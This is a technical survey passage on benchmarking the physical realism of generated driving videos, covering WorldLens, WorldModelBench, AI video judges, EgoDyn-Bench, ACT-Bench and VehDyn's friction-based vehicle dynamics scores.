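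Fan and Favaro also found that clips with little motion score very well on this test. MAGI-1 had the lowest error with fixed blobs, but 45% of its clips had too little camera motion for a meaningful test. In the rest, the fixed scene typically explained none of the visible motion. Estimating the camera's position can also fail, as in DrivingGen. WorldLens avoids that problem by using known camera positions, and it separates background from vehicles, but its clips have only 16 frames per camera, a little over a second of driving. *RoboPhys-3D* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, tests for slower drift by measuring how the share of correct matches falls as the interval between frames grows.

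### The WorldLens benchmark

Geometry is one part of WorldLens, which has 24 dimensions in five groups.

| Aspect | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Generation | Fidelity, coherence and consistency of objects; stability of depth, appearance and semantic labels; FVD; agreement between cameras |
| Reconstruction | Error at the original views; depth error; image quality and FVD along new paths |
| Action-following | Path error; open-loop driving score; route completion; closed-loop driving score |
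| Downstream tasks | Map segmentation; 3D detection; 3D tracking; prediction of occupied space |
| Human preference | World realism; physical plausibility; 3D and 4D consistency; behavioural safety |

Liang and colleagues tested the same six models in every group except action-following, where they used a partly different set. For many dimensions they also report the score of real nuScenes video on the same test as a ceiling. The table shows some of the results. Higher is better except in the two error columns.

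| Model | Object fidelity | Matches between cameras | Re-rendering error | Depth error | 3D detection | 3D tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicDrive | 28.5% | 186 | 0.140 | 0.115 | 22.4% | 7.9% |
| DreamForge | 32.0% | 195 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 26.7% | 10.3% |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 27.4% | 303 | 0.093 | 0.073 | 30.9% | 13.3% |
| OpenDWM | 36.3% | 211 | 0.065 | 0.088 | 22.0% | 6.9% |
| DiST-4D | 30.3% | 390 | 0.066 | 0.080 | 33.2% | 15.3% |
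| X-Scene | 27.2% | 201 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 29.9% | 8.8% |
| Real video | 60.2% | 571 | 0.056 | – | 44.7% | 36.3% |

A 3D detection score of 33.2% on generated video is about three-quarters of the 44.7% that the same detector reaches on real footage. In tracking, the gap is wider, and the best model scores less than half as high as real video.

For a few measures, the score of real footage is a less useful ceiling. DrivingGen counts objects that vanish without cause, while WorldLens tracks each car or pedestrian and compares its appearance from frame to frame. On the WorldLens measure, OpenDWM's pedestrians score 84.2% and real ones 83.3%. Real people turn and move their limbs, which changes their appearance, so a higher score than theirs doesn't mean the generated pedestrians are more realistic.

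*Is Your Driving World Model an All-Around Player?* (Kong, Liang and colleagues, May 2026) reports the same benchmark scores for the same six models. The results therefore cover systems published up to 2025, not newer ones such as *HelloWorld*.

### Realistic cars that a detector struggles to find

OpenDWM has the highest overall object fidelity, which is measured by a classifier's confidence that the image of each generated car or pedestrian does show a car or pedestrian. OpenDWM leads on vehicles, with 34.0% against 28.0% for DiST-4D, but DreamForge leads on pedestrians, with 77.1% against OpenDWM's 56.7%. The overall scores work out to a weighting of 90% vehicles and 10% pedestrians, so DreamForge's lead on pedestrians hardly affects them.

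The detection test uses BEVFusion, a network trained on real driving data to detect road users in three dimensions. Liang and colleagues run it on the generated images and compare its boxes with the boxes the world model received as input. On OpenDWM's output it scores 22.0%, the lowest of the six and about a third below DiST-4D. The boxes it matches are off by 1.04 m on average, against 0.93 m for DiST-4D and 0.74 m for real video.

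This gap does not show that OpenDWM's geometry is bad, because in the reconstruction test its re-rendering error equals DiST-4D's and its depth error is only slightly larger. Liang and colleagues suggest that training on several datasets may have made OpenDWM's images look less like the nuScenes footage the detector was trained on. DiST-4D also benefits from generating depth together with the images and, like DriveDreamer-2, from using real frames from the recording. Liang and colleagues credit these frames with improving depth and agreement between cameras by 20–30%, so part of both models' lead may come from better inputs.

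A classifier that recognises a car and a detector that locates one test different abilities, and for training data the second matters more.

### Human ratings and an automatic rater

Ten annotators in two groups rated the videos from 1 to 10. Next to each video they saw a semantic mask, a depth map and the 3D boxes. Both groups scored every clip, and when their scores diverged, the clip was evaluated again. The work took over 930 hours and produced 26,808 scores with written reasons.

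People rated these videos poorly, and their ratings barely separate the models. The average scores lie between 2 and 3 on every criterion, and the median is 2 for every model on every criterion. For physical plausibility, DiST-4D averages 2.58, and the other five models average between 2.29 and 2.38. For five of the six models, at least three quarters of the clips got a 2 for physical plausibility, the lowest score that any clip received. The small differences between the averages therefore come from a minority of better clips.

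Kong and colleagues conclude that observers are sensitive to geometry, because models with more consistent geometry also got higher ratings for realism. The averages suggest this, but the annotators had the depth map and boxes on the screen, so someone who watches only the video might not notice the same faults.

Liang and colleagues then used these scores to train an automatic rater, adapting the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B to give a score and a short reason for each criterion. On videos from generators outside its training data, it identified vehicles passing through buildings and a camera that lifted off the road. The researchers offer only such examples as evidence that it agrees with people, and report no overall error rate. An error rate would need to be compared with a baseline, because a rater that always gave a 2 would match the human score for physical plausibility on most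 clips.

### Why planners fail inside generated worlds

WorldLens tests action-following by having a driving planner use the generated images, in a set-up taken from *DriveArena* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2024). A conventional traffic program moves all vehicles on a map and detects collisions. Every half second, it passes the layout of the road and the vehicles to the world model, which generates the camera images. The planner receives these images and returns a path. In closed loop, the traffic program moves the ego vehicle along this path, and the run ends if the vehicle hits something or leaves the road. In open loop, the program drives the ego vehicle itself and only scores the planner's path.

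In open loop, the planner scored between 71.2% and 78.9%, depending on the world model. In closed loop, it completed between 6.9% (MagicDrive) and 13.5% (RLGF) of the route. Kong and colleagues infer that the generated worlds "lack the causal and physical consistency required for sustained autonomous control". The design of the test makes this inference hard to support, and there are other explanations.

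The two percentages measure different things. The open-loop score rates each planned path over a few seconds for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Route completion measures how much of the route the planner covers before its first serious mistake. Yang and colleagues' routes took about 120 seconds, or 240 decisions. If each decision had a 3% chance of ending the run, the planner would cover about 13.5% of the route on average. Real mistakes are less evenly spread. In *DriveArena*, the planner UniAD mostly failed at the first junction where it had to turn. UniAD completed only 13.7% of the route, but its path quality score was about the same in closed loop (0.667) as in open loop (0.636), so route completion can be low without a large drop in path quality.

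The traffic program determines how every vehicle moves and whether two of them collide, so the failures cannot come from bad vehicle physics learned by the world model. The world model can still draw a road edge in the wrong place, make a car hard to recognise, or produce a view that is inconsistent from one moment to the next. These are faults of geometry and appearance, and drift may make some of them worse. To separate drift from other image faults, a tester could restart the generation from clean images at intervals and see whether the planner gets further. WorldLens reports no such comparison.

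The planner could also be at fault, since UniAD was trained on real nuScenes images. In open loop, however, the generated style alone does little harm. On the nuScenes drives, Yang and colleagues measured a score of 0.910 with real images and 0.902 with generated ones. They attribute the small difference partly to UniAD's heavy reliance on the ego vehicle's own motion, which would let it score well without relying much on the images. On new routes with new traffic, the score fell to 0.636 with the same image generator.

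UniAD also fails without a generative world model. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran it in closed loop in scenes reconstructed from real recordings, where the images stay close to the original footage. It scored zero in 349 of 433 scenes, and in 236 of those it had left the road or its route. The scenes were drivable, since a planner they had trained in similar ones scored zero in only about 35. In another simulator built on reconstructions, UniAD covered 49% of the route. That is far more than in WorldLens, but the routes differ, so the gap can't be attributed to generated images alone.

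The differences between world models are still informative, because the models were tested with the same traffic program and procedure. RLGF's planner got about twice as far as MagicDrive's. But the test has only five sequences, and it leaves out OpenDWM and DiST-4D, the models with the cleanest reconstructions. Only MagicDrive and DreamForge have scores for both reconstruction and closed-loop driving. DreamForge is better at both, but two models are too few to show that better geometry leads to better driving.

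Closed-loop tests with generated images can be useful for ranking planners. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* tested six versions of an in-house driving policy this way, and their order matched the order in real vehicles, with absolute correlations of 0.88 and 0.84 for two kinds of mistake.

### A solid scene with impossible events

Geometric tests don't check cause and effect. Suppose we play backwards a real recording in which one car brakes and the car behind it brakes a second later. Every frame is still a true picture of the street, neighbouring cameras still agree, and depth changes by the same amount between frames. The same blobs, following their paths in reverse, reproduce the whole video. The reversed clip should therefore get practically the same geometric scores as the original, even though the car behind now changes speed a second before the car it was reacting to.

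A car that stops in 14 m on ice would also pass this test, because the reconstruction places a vehicle's blobs wherever the vehicle appears in each frame and does not limit how quickly its speed changes. Two cars could even drive through each other without much reconstruction error if each kept its shape.

In WorldLens's reconstruction and detection tests, the world models have little opportunity to make such mistakes because they receive boxes with the recorded positions of the road users. A good score therefore shows only that a model can draw the recorded traffic as a consistent three-dimensional scene.

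Geometry still matters for testing motion, because a tester can only measure a stopping distance in a scene that keeps its size, but it does not have to be exact. The depth errors in WorldLens are between 7% and 12%, while a car braking to a full stop from 15 m/s travels four times as far on ice as on dry asphalt. A tester can therefore still see that the road's grip had no effect on the braking, even in a video with visible geometric faults.

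## Can people or AI judges see whether the physics is right?

A person watching a recording played backwards would probably notice something wrong, but the geometric tests do not detect it. Many researchers therefore ask people to judge the physics directly. Because human judging is slow and expensive, researchers also use AI judges, which are vision-language models that answer questions about a video.

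### Questions, scales and choices

The simplest format is a yes-or-no question. For the driving model *M4World* (2026), an AI judge answers questions such as whether the scene is sunny. *Learning Explicit Physical Parameter Control and Benchmarking for Video Generation* (2026) uses the same format for physics, with questions about objects that pass through each other, break gravity or deform abnormally. The score is the share of questions the video passes:

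$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g(a_k)$$

Here K is the number of questions, and g(a_k) is 1 if the answer to question *k* is a pass and 0 otherwise. Every question has the same weight, so with ten questions, a video in which a car drives through a lorry scores 90% if it passes the other nine.

Raters can use a scale to record how serious a fault is, but they use scales differently, and some use very little of the range. In WorldLens, the median rating was 2 out of 10 for every model. *PhysVista* (2026) therefore combines a scale from 1 to 5 with a choice between two videos, which depends less on how each rater uses the scale. In *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), 15 driving experts compared videos of 60 scenarios and preferred the new model to OpenDWM in 59 of them and to a stronger rival, HorizonDrive, in 43. But a choice between two videos shows only which one is better, not whether either is physically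 possible. For example, if one car stops in 14 m on ice and another in 20 m, the second is closer to the truth even though both distances are impossibly short.

### WorldModelBench and its trained judge

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *WorldModelBench*, combined yes-or-no questions with a scale. They gave 14 video generators 350 prompts from seven domains, 50 of them from driving. For each video, voters answered eight questions. One rated on a scale from 0 to 3 how well the video followed its instruction, and two concerned image quality. The other five asked whether the video broke a physical law:

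- Objects do not start moving without a force.
- Solid objects do not deform or change size irregularly.
- Liquids flow naturally.
- Objects do not pass through each other.
- Objects do not float.

The 65 voters completed 8,336 forms, giving about 67,000 answers. When two voters rated the same pair of videos, they agreed on which was better 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An automatic judge cannot agree with people's labels much more often than people agree with each other.

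Li and colleagues then trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model on these answers and tested it on 713 other videos. It was wrong on 24.0% of the physics labels when it answered directly and on 29.7% when it first wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4o was wrong on 36.0%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 28.3% at best. Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench*, a later test of AI judges, attributes the 24.0% to the model before training, which would mean that training made its physics judgements worse.

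The judge is weak on either reading of the error rate. Voters saw no violation in about 83% of cases, averaged over the 14 generators and five laws. If the error rate counts single labels, a judge that always answered "no violation" would be wrong only about 17% of the time, less often than any model in the comparison.

The trained judge is more accurate when its scores are averaged over hundreds of videos, because errors on single videos partly cancel. Its mean score for each generator differed from the mean human score by 4.1% on average, and it ranked the generators in almost the same order. However, the judge had been trained on most of the videos in this comparison, and it overrated 13 of the 14 generators.

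*Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* (2026) uses this judge to measure physical plausibility, and *StressDream* (2026) uses it to check that steered driving videos stay plausible.

### What people cannot see

Researchers treat human answers as the truth when they evaluate automatic judges, so even a judge with a perfect score would share people's blind spots. *PhyMetric* (2026) uses the majority answers of 50 annotators as a ceiling for what an automatic judge can achieve.

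Human vision is poor at judging acceleration. Mueller and Timney (2016), in *Visual Acceleration Perception for Simple and Complex Motion Patterns*, showed seven observers two fields of moving dots, one at constant speed and one that sped up or slowed down over 0.75 seconds. Observers could pick the changing field 75% of the time only when its speed changed by about 26% to 41% of its average, whereas people can tell two constant speeds apart when they differ by 4% to 7%. Speed is harder to judge in traffic. In *The role of eye movements in perceiving vehicle speed and time-to-arrival*, observers at a simulated roadside could only distinguish approaching cars whose speeds differed by about 18 km/h. Wessels and Oberfeld (2024), in *A binary acceleration signal reduces overestimation in pedestrians' visual time-to-collision estimation*, found that people estimate when an accelerating car will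 arrive as if it kept its current speed, so they expect it too late.

A car braking from 15 m/s stops after 18.8 m at 6 m/s² and after 14.1 m at 8 m/s². One second into braking, its speed is 9 m/s in the first case and 7 m/s in the second, a difference of about 7 km/h. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, the limit is 6.9 m/s², so only the gentler stop is possible. None of these experiments compared exactly these two stops. A viewer who saw them side by side might notice that one car stops later, but a rater who watches a single clip sees an ordinary hard stop in either case.

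The WorldModelBench questions would not help the rater. The car that stops in 14 m on ice keeps its shape, stays on the ground, touches nothing and slows down because its brakes are on, so it passes all five laws. *VehDyn* (Wang and colleagues) calls such errors "visually unremarkable but physically invalid", yet reports that its measured score agrees closely with human judgement. Both can be true if raters mostly respond to the large faults that separate good models from bad ones. In that case, the agreement supports the ranking of the models but is little evidence that the score measures deceleration correctly.

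*PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a generated video looks right but doesn't show the effect of a cause the viewer cannot see. The study gave four video generators a picture of a robot and a text that specified a hidden property, for example that the tea in a pot was as thick as molasses. Raters scored how plausible the visible physics was and, separately, whether the video showed the stated property. They found 47 of 119 clips plausible, but 34 of those 47 did not show the property. One generator, whose robot often barely moved, produced 21 of the 34, but the other three still failed to show the property in 13 of their 26 plausible clips. Raters judging only plausibility would have missed all 34 failures; these raters could catch them because they knew the property and its effect was large.

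### What AI judges miss

People are much better than AI judges at noticing visible faults. For *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), 16 untrained viewers made over 12,000 judgements on a mix of real clips and generated clips with clear physical faults. The score is the share of real clips a viewer calls realistic minus the share of generated clips they call realistic, so 0 means the viewer cannot tell them apart. On third-person footage, viewers scored between 25 and 37 points, depending on the generator, while the best of ten AI judges scored 19. On first-person footage, viewers scored between 48 and 62, and the best AI judge scored only 10. A car's front camera also films in first person, but these clips showed kitchens. The comparison favours people because it includes only generated clips in which people had already found a fault, so it could not reveal faults that AI judges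 notice and people miss.

A judge of driving video also has to perceive the ego vehicle's own motion. Schäfer, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *EgoDyn-Bench*, asking more than 20 models 14,000 questions about 1,000 three-second clips. Half the clips came from nuScenes and half from CARLA, whose images they restyled to look real. The questions covered, for example, whether the car braked hard, which way it turned and whether it braked before turning. Schäfer and colleagues calculated the answers from the vehicle's recorded speed, acceleration and rotation, not from human labels, so the benchmark measures correctness rather than agreement with people.

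The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached a balanced accuracy of 47.0%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rate over the possible answers, so a model gains nothing by always choosing the most common one. For six of the 14 question types, Schäfer and colleagues could also compute an answer with visual odometry, an old technique that recovers the camera's path from the pixels and is also used in DrivingGen. On these questions, visual odometry scored 63.8%, against 59.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55.1% for GPT-5.1.

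Further experiments with a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, suggest the cause. It scored 38.9% with the frames in order, 39.0% with them shuffled and 37.0% with a single frame. When Schäfer and colleagues removed the images and gave the model a text summary of the car's motion, the score rose to 59.6%. The model could answer many questions about braking and turning from numbers but extracted hardly any motion from the video. Its answers were also almost always consistent with each other, which could make them look more trustworthy than they are.

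*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a related weakness in 21 models asked to estimate sizes, speeds and accelerations in numbers. The models relied more on what is usual for such objects than on the video. This is a serious problem for a test of physics, because a model that assumes an ordinary braking distance will report one even for a car on ice.

EgoDyn-Bench contains only correct motion, so it cannot show whether a model detects violations. Reka tested this with 250 pairs of videos made in a physics simulator. The videos in each pair show the same scene, but in one an object vanishes, passes through another, moves without a cause, changes shape or hovers. Reka's program inserts each violation, so nobody needs to judge whether it is there. The objects are numbered and the frames have a counter. For each physical law, the model outputs whether the video breaks it, which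 object is involved and when.

Reka scores the answers with F1, which combines the share of reported violations that are real (precision, P) and the share of real violations that the model reports (recall, R):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A judge that always answers "no violation" gets an F1 of 0, however rare violations are. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.5%. Reka counts an answer as correct only if it also identifies the right object and frames, so the model may have noticed some violations without getting credit for them.

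When objects vanished near the edge of the picture, models often answered that they had left the scene, although their paths did not lead out of it. Cars leave the picture at its edges all the time in driving video, and DrivingGen's test for vanishing road users relies on a vision-language model to tell whether a car has left or vanished. Reka also found signs that models skip frames. They read back all the numbers printed on the frames when the numbers were consecutive, but in some cases only 80% when they were random. A model that skips frames can miss a fault that lasts a single frame.

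### Combining judges

Combining several AI judges did not remove their errors in *WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on 468 robot videos that people had labelled for whether the robot completed its task. The best judge, Kimi-K2.5, was right 74.4% of the time and had an F1 of 69.5%. Some judges reported too many successes, and one reported too many failures.

A majority vote works when the judges misjudge different videos. If three judges were each right 74% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 83% of the time. But a video that is hard for one judge may be hard for all, and if two of the three lean towards "success", the vote will too.

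Khose and colleagues used a detector, rather than more judges, to follow each object and compare its presence and position with a real recording. By this measure, the generator Cosmos Predict2 invented fewer objects than its successor, Predict2.5. Robot policies trained with the older generator also succeeded more often, at 95.5% against 86.7%. This comparison covers only two models, and the method can't check a generated future that has no matching recording.

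Milkey and colleagues improved their judges without using a recording. When asked in general whether a video was plausible, most of ten vision-language models performed near chance. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random plausible clip above a random implausible one, where 0.5 is guessing. Listing specific errors in the question, such as objects that vanish or move without contact, raised Qwen3-VL-32B's AUC from 0.55 to 0.75 on ordinary prompts. The full system, which combined all ten models with measurements of motion, reached 0.72 over all clips. But for clips with hidden properties, giving every clip the average rating of its generator worked just as well (0.72 against 0.71), so much of the apparent skill may come from recognising which generators are bad.

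### What to leave to a judge and what to measure

AI judges remain useful because they are cheap and can respond to faults that nobody wrote a formula for. The automatic rater of WorldLens, for example, picked out vehicles that drove through buildings. A formula for tyre grip cannot detect that two parked cars have merged into one. Reka points out that even gravity requires context, since whether a hovering object is an error depends on what supports it. The models in most of these studies date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may miss less. But better vision would not show a judge how much grip the road has or the scale of the scene, and a tester needs both to decide whether a stop was possible.

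| Level | What a viewer can settle | What needs measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Whether a car vanished or merged with another | Brief or partly hidden disappearances, which a tracker finds more reliably |
| Geometry | Whether a building bends or melts | Slow drift in size and distance |
| Feasible motion | Gross errors, such as a car that jumps sideways | Whether speed, braking and turning stay within the limits of grip |
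| Interaction | Whether one car passes through another | Whether gaps, reaction times and speeds after an impact are right |
| Response to causes | Whether a large effect goes in the right direction, if the viewer sees both videos | The size of the effect |

At the first level, people still judge better than AI, and an AI judge needs specific questions and preferably the objects' positions. At the last level, the judge in What-If World, a benchmark that changes one detail of a prompt at a time, can tell some cases apart by eye, such as a full stop on dry asphalt and one on ice. But if the friction coefficient falls only from 0.8 to 0.6, the shortest possible stop from 15 m/s grows from 14 m to 19 m, and a tester has to measure the difference.

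## Does the car move as a real car would?

To measure a difference of a few metres in stopping distance, a tester has to recover the car's motion from the generated video and compare it with the motion the road allows. ACT-Bench, from 2024, recovers the motion to check whether a generated car follows its command. VehDyn, the benchmark Wang and colleagues used to compare twelve models, also checks whether the motion fits the road's grip, the speed and the type of vehicle.

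### From pixels to acceleration

VehDyn recovers the camera's path by visual odometry, with a system called DPVO, from Teed, Lipson and Deng's *Deep Patch Visual Odometry* (2022). In every frame, DPVO picks 96 small patches at random positions, and a neural network estimates where each patch appears in neighbouring frames. The software then searches for the camera positions and rotations, T, and the patch depths, d, that minimise (in simplified form)

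$$\sum_{k,j} w_{kj}\,\lVert \pi_j(T, d_k) - q_{kj} \rVert^2$$

Here q_kj is the point in frame *j* where the network places patch *k*, π_j(T, d_k) is where the patch should appear if the camera moved as T describes, and w_kj is the network's confidence.

The search adjusts only the ten most recent key frames, so an early error stays in the path and later ones add to it. Moving objects and lost patches cause larger errors. DPVO also first guesses each new camera position by assuming the speed has not changed. If blur or a featureless road leaves few reliable patches, the estimate may stay close to that guess, and sudden braking would look gentler than it was.

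The reconstruction has no absolute scale because the video comes from a single camera. Wang and colleagues know that their camera was 2.5 m above the ground, so they fit a plane to the reconstructed road, measure the camera's height ĥ above it in the reconstruction's own units, and multiply all distances by 2.5/ĥ. If ĥ is 10% too small, every distance, speed and acceleration is about 11% too large. *Dense Prediction Transformer for Scale Estimation in Monocular Visual Odometry* (2022) shows on recorded drives that scale can also drift along a path, which a single factor for the whole clip cannot correct. Published accuracy figures often exclude scale errors. Teed and colleagues report an average position error of 0.21 m for DPVO on TartanAir, a standard test collection, but they rescale each path to fit the true one before measuring.

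Next, the tester converts the camera's pose (its position and rotation) into the vehicle's. In VehDyn, the camera is fixed relative to the car, 8.5 m behind it, so the conversion is a constant shift in position, and the camera's pitch, roll and yaw (nose up or down, lean to the side, change of heading) are also the car's. At that distance, a 2° error in heading moves the car's calculated position about 0.3 m sideways. The camera is fixed relative to the car only in the simulator. In a generated video, the car can slide or turn within the picture while the background moves correctly, and odometry that follows the background would not detect this.

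The last step turns positions into speeds and accelerations. For three neighbouring frames, the acceleration is approximately

$$a_t \approx \frac{x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

where Δt is the time between frames. At 30 frames per second, an error of 1 mm in the middle position changes the result by 1.8 m/s², almost the entire grip available on ice. Smoothing reduces this noise, but it also flattens the short peaks of a hard stop.

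The size of the total error depends on the method. Wang and colleagues ran three recovery methods on the true videos of their simulated drives, whose exact motion is known. The average position error was 0.51 m with DPVO, 0.59 m with the method from the driving model GEM and 2.20 m with the one from DrivingGen. Errors are larger still when the camera is unknown and the vehicles crash. In *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the recovered paths of single vehicles in simulated collisions were off by 2.63 m on average. Most of this error was in the scale, since rescaling the paths to fit the true ones reduced it to 0.91 m.

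These figures come from footage of consistent scenes, and the software can do worse on generated video. Dou and colleagues found that different regions of a generated frame can imply different camera movements. No single camera path is then correct, but the software still returns one. In *Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation*, Oh and Yun (2026) inserted corrupted frames into videos and ran DROID-SLAM, a relative of DPVO, on them. The leftover mismatch between expected and observed points sometimes fell to zero, which looks like a perfect result but probably meant that the software had found no matching points.

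### ACT-Bench: does the car go where the command says?

Arai, Ishihara and colleagues (2024), in *ACT-Bench*, combined short nuScenes clips with paths for the car to follow, such as a left curve or a gradual stop. They gave 2,286 such pairs to two driving world models, Vista and their own Terra, and compared the path in each generated video with the command. Two standard measures express the distance:

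$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert \hat p_T - p_T \rVert$$

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the recovered position p̂ and the commanded position p over all T time steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is this distance at the last time step.

Over videos of 4.4 seconds, Terra had an average displacement error (ADE) of 3.98 m and Vista 4.50 m. The type of manoeuvre in the video matched the command 44% of the time for Terra and 31% for Vista. The conditions were not equal, because Terra takes a command for every frame while Vista takes one for each round of generation, which makes Vista's car jerk where two rounds meet.

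To recover the paths, Arai and colleagues trained a neural network on nuScenes. On real clips its ADE was 0.81 m, against 7.52 m for DROID-SLAM combined with a depth network. This comparison favors the trained network because many validation clips must share footage with training clips. The 8,407 validation clips were chosen at random from the team's four-second nuScenes clips, but the whole dataset has room for only about 5,000 such clips without overlap. For cars that were standing still, the network's average error was 0.76 m, against 0.06 m for DROID-SLAM. Because the network was trained on ordinary driving, it may also output the nearest ordinary path when a car's movement is impossible.

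Displacement errors are also limited in a more basic way as a test of physics, because a model that follows an impossible command perfectly has zero error. *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* describes a model that corrects impossible paths before generating the video. This correction increases the model's error relative to the original command. The ego vehicle's path also doesn't show what happens around it. In one ACT-Bench example, the command is for the ego vehicle to stop behind another car, and the car in front also stops, for no reason.

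### VehDyn: a simulator that supplies the answer

Recorded drives cannot supply matched references, so Wang and colleagues linked two simulators. A controller in CARLA issues throttle, brake and steering commands, and CarSim calculates how the vehicle responds. CARLA then moves the car to match and draws the next frame. CarSim updates the motion 2,000 times a second and CARLA draws 30 frames a second, so the car's exact state is recorded for every frame.

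The dataset includes every combination of six factors:

- five vehicles, from a Mini Cooper S to a Tesla Cybertruck
- four surfaces: dry asphalt (μ = 0.85), wet asphalt (0.70), dry stone (0.60) and wet stone (0.50)
- three manoeuvres: emergency braking, a lane change to the left and one to the right
- four speeds: 20, 54, 72 and 108 km/h
- 14 straight stretches of road
- three heights of the sun

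This gives 10,080 configurations, each with ten five-second episodes. Any two clips that differ in one factor form a controlled comparison.

The benchmark scores a video on three levels. Trajectory alignment is measured by ADE and FDE. Kinematic consistency compares forward speed and pitch during braking, and sideways speed, roll and yaw during lane changes. It uses the root-mean-square error, which weights large deviations more heavily. Dynamic consistency covers the limits of grip and the response to changed conditions. Wang and colleagues convert each result to a scale from 0 to 1, average the results within each level and add the three averages, so a perfect total is 3.

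### The friction circle

A tyre has one budget of grip for braking, accelerating and turning. The forward acceleration a_x and the sideways acceleration a_y together may not exceed it:

$$\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2} \le \mu g$$

The possible combinations of a_x and a_y, when plotted, lie within a circle of radius μg. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² while turning with a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s² has a combined acceleration of 7.1 m/s². This is possible on a road with μ = 0.8, where the limit is 7.8 m/s², but not on one with μ = 0.7, where the limit is 6.9 m/s². The braking or the turning alone would be possible on both roads.

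Stopping in 14 m on ice requires a deceleration of about 7.8 m/s², but the limit on ice is about 2 m/s², so the car fails in every frame where it brakes. VehDyn does not include ice, but the same stop would also fail on its wet stone, where the limit is 4.9 m/s².

VehDyn calculates the share of frames during the manoeuvre that stay within the limit, plus a tolerance of 0.5 m/s² for noise and effects such as air resistance. This share can understate a violation. Suppose the manoeuvre covers the whole five-second clip, as it would in the true drive, where a full stop on ice takes 7.6 seconds. The car that brakes impossibly hard stops after 1.9 seconds and stands still for the other 3.1. The frames in which it stands still all satisfy the limit, so the clip would score about 0.62.

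Like the stopping-distance formula, the friction circle cannot detect when a car responds too little. A car that ignores an emergency and continues at constant speed passes in every frame, so the benchmark must also test whether the car responds at all.

### Direction, size and trend of the response

For that purpose, Wang and colleagues compare pairs of clips that differ only in vehicle, friction or speed. From each clip they extract quantities such as the braking distance, the peak pitch and the peak sideways acceleration. Let Δ be the true difference in one of these quantities between the two clips of a pair, and Δ̂ the difference recovered from the generated videos. The benchmark calculates three scores:

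- Direction is the share of pairs in which Δ̂ and Δ have the same sign.
- Size is the average of exp(−|Δ̂ − Δ|/s), where *s* is the standard deviation of the quantity across the true drives.
- Trend covers a series of conditions, such as the four speeds. It is (1 + ρ)/2, where the rank correlation ρ is 1 if the generated values rise and fall in the same order as the true ones, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

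For a car at 15 m/s, the shortest possible stop is 13.5 m on dry asphalt and 22.9 m on wet stone, so the difference Δ is 9.4 m. If a model generates stops of 14 m on the asphalt and 18 m on the stone, the direction is right because the stop is longer on wet stone. But the 4 m difference is 5.4 m too small, and since *s* is 29.2 m for braking distances, the size score is 0.83.

A model that shows identical stops on both surfaces would still get 0.72 for size. The dataset contains speeds from 20 to 108 km/h, so the standard deviation is large and makes the effect of friction at a moderate speed look minor. The size score is therefore a weak test of whether a model accounts for grip, and the direction score is more informative.

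### What the twelve models did

Wang and colleagues tested five general video generators, three models for physical tasks and four driving world models. They trained all of them further on VehDyn clips, except one copy of Cosmos 3 Nano, which they tested in its original state. The last column of the table ranks the models by visual scores from DrivingGen and WorldScore, a benchmark for generated scenes.

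| Model | Input besides the first frame | ADE (m) | Friction | Direction | Size | Trend | VehDyn rank | Visual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True video | – | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.80 | – | – |
| DrivingWorld | Poses | 1.91 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1 | 9 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | Text | 2.43 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 2 | 4 |
| LTX-Video 2.5 | Text | 1.67 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3 | 1 |
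| GEM | Path | 3.11 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 4 | 11 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano, original | Text | 2.74 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 5 | 7 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | Text | 2.80 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 6 | 8 |
| SkyReels-V2 | Text | 2.85 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 7 | 2 |
| Vista | Path | 4.18 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 8 | 12 |
| Wan 2.2 | Text | 3.62 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 9 | 3 |
| Cosmos-Dreams | Text | 3.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 10 | 5 |
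| Epona | Poses | 5.78 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 11 | 10 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Text | 6.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 12 | 6 |

Wang and colleagues find that ten models score within 20% of the true video on trajectory alignment, and call these scores nearly saturated. Part of the reason is that ADE is converted to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 23.9 m scores 0 and 0.14 m scores 1, so Vista's ADE of 4.18 m still scores 0.83. In metres, even the best model's error is more than three times that of the true video. Errors of this size can be as large as the difference between a possible stop and an impossible one. With μ = 0.7, a car travelling at 15 m/s needs at least 16.4 m to stop, so the 14 m stop is impossible. The two stopping points are 2.4 m apart, and the smallest FDE of any model is about as large (2.3 m).

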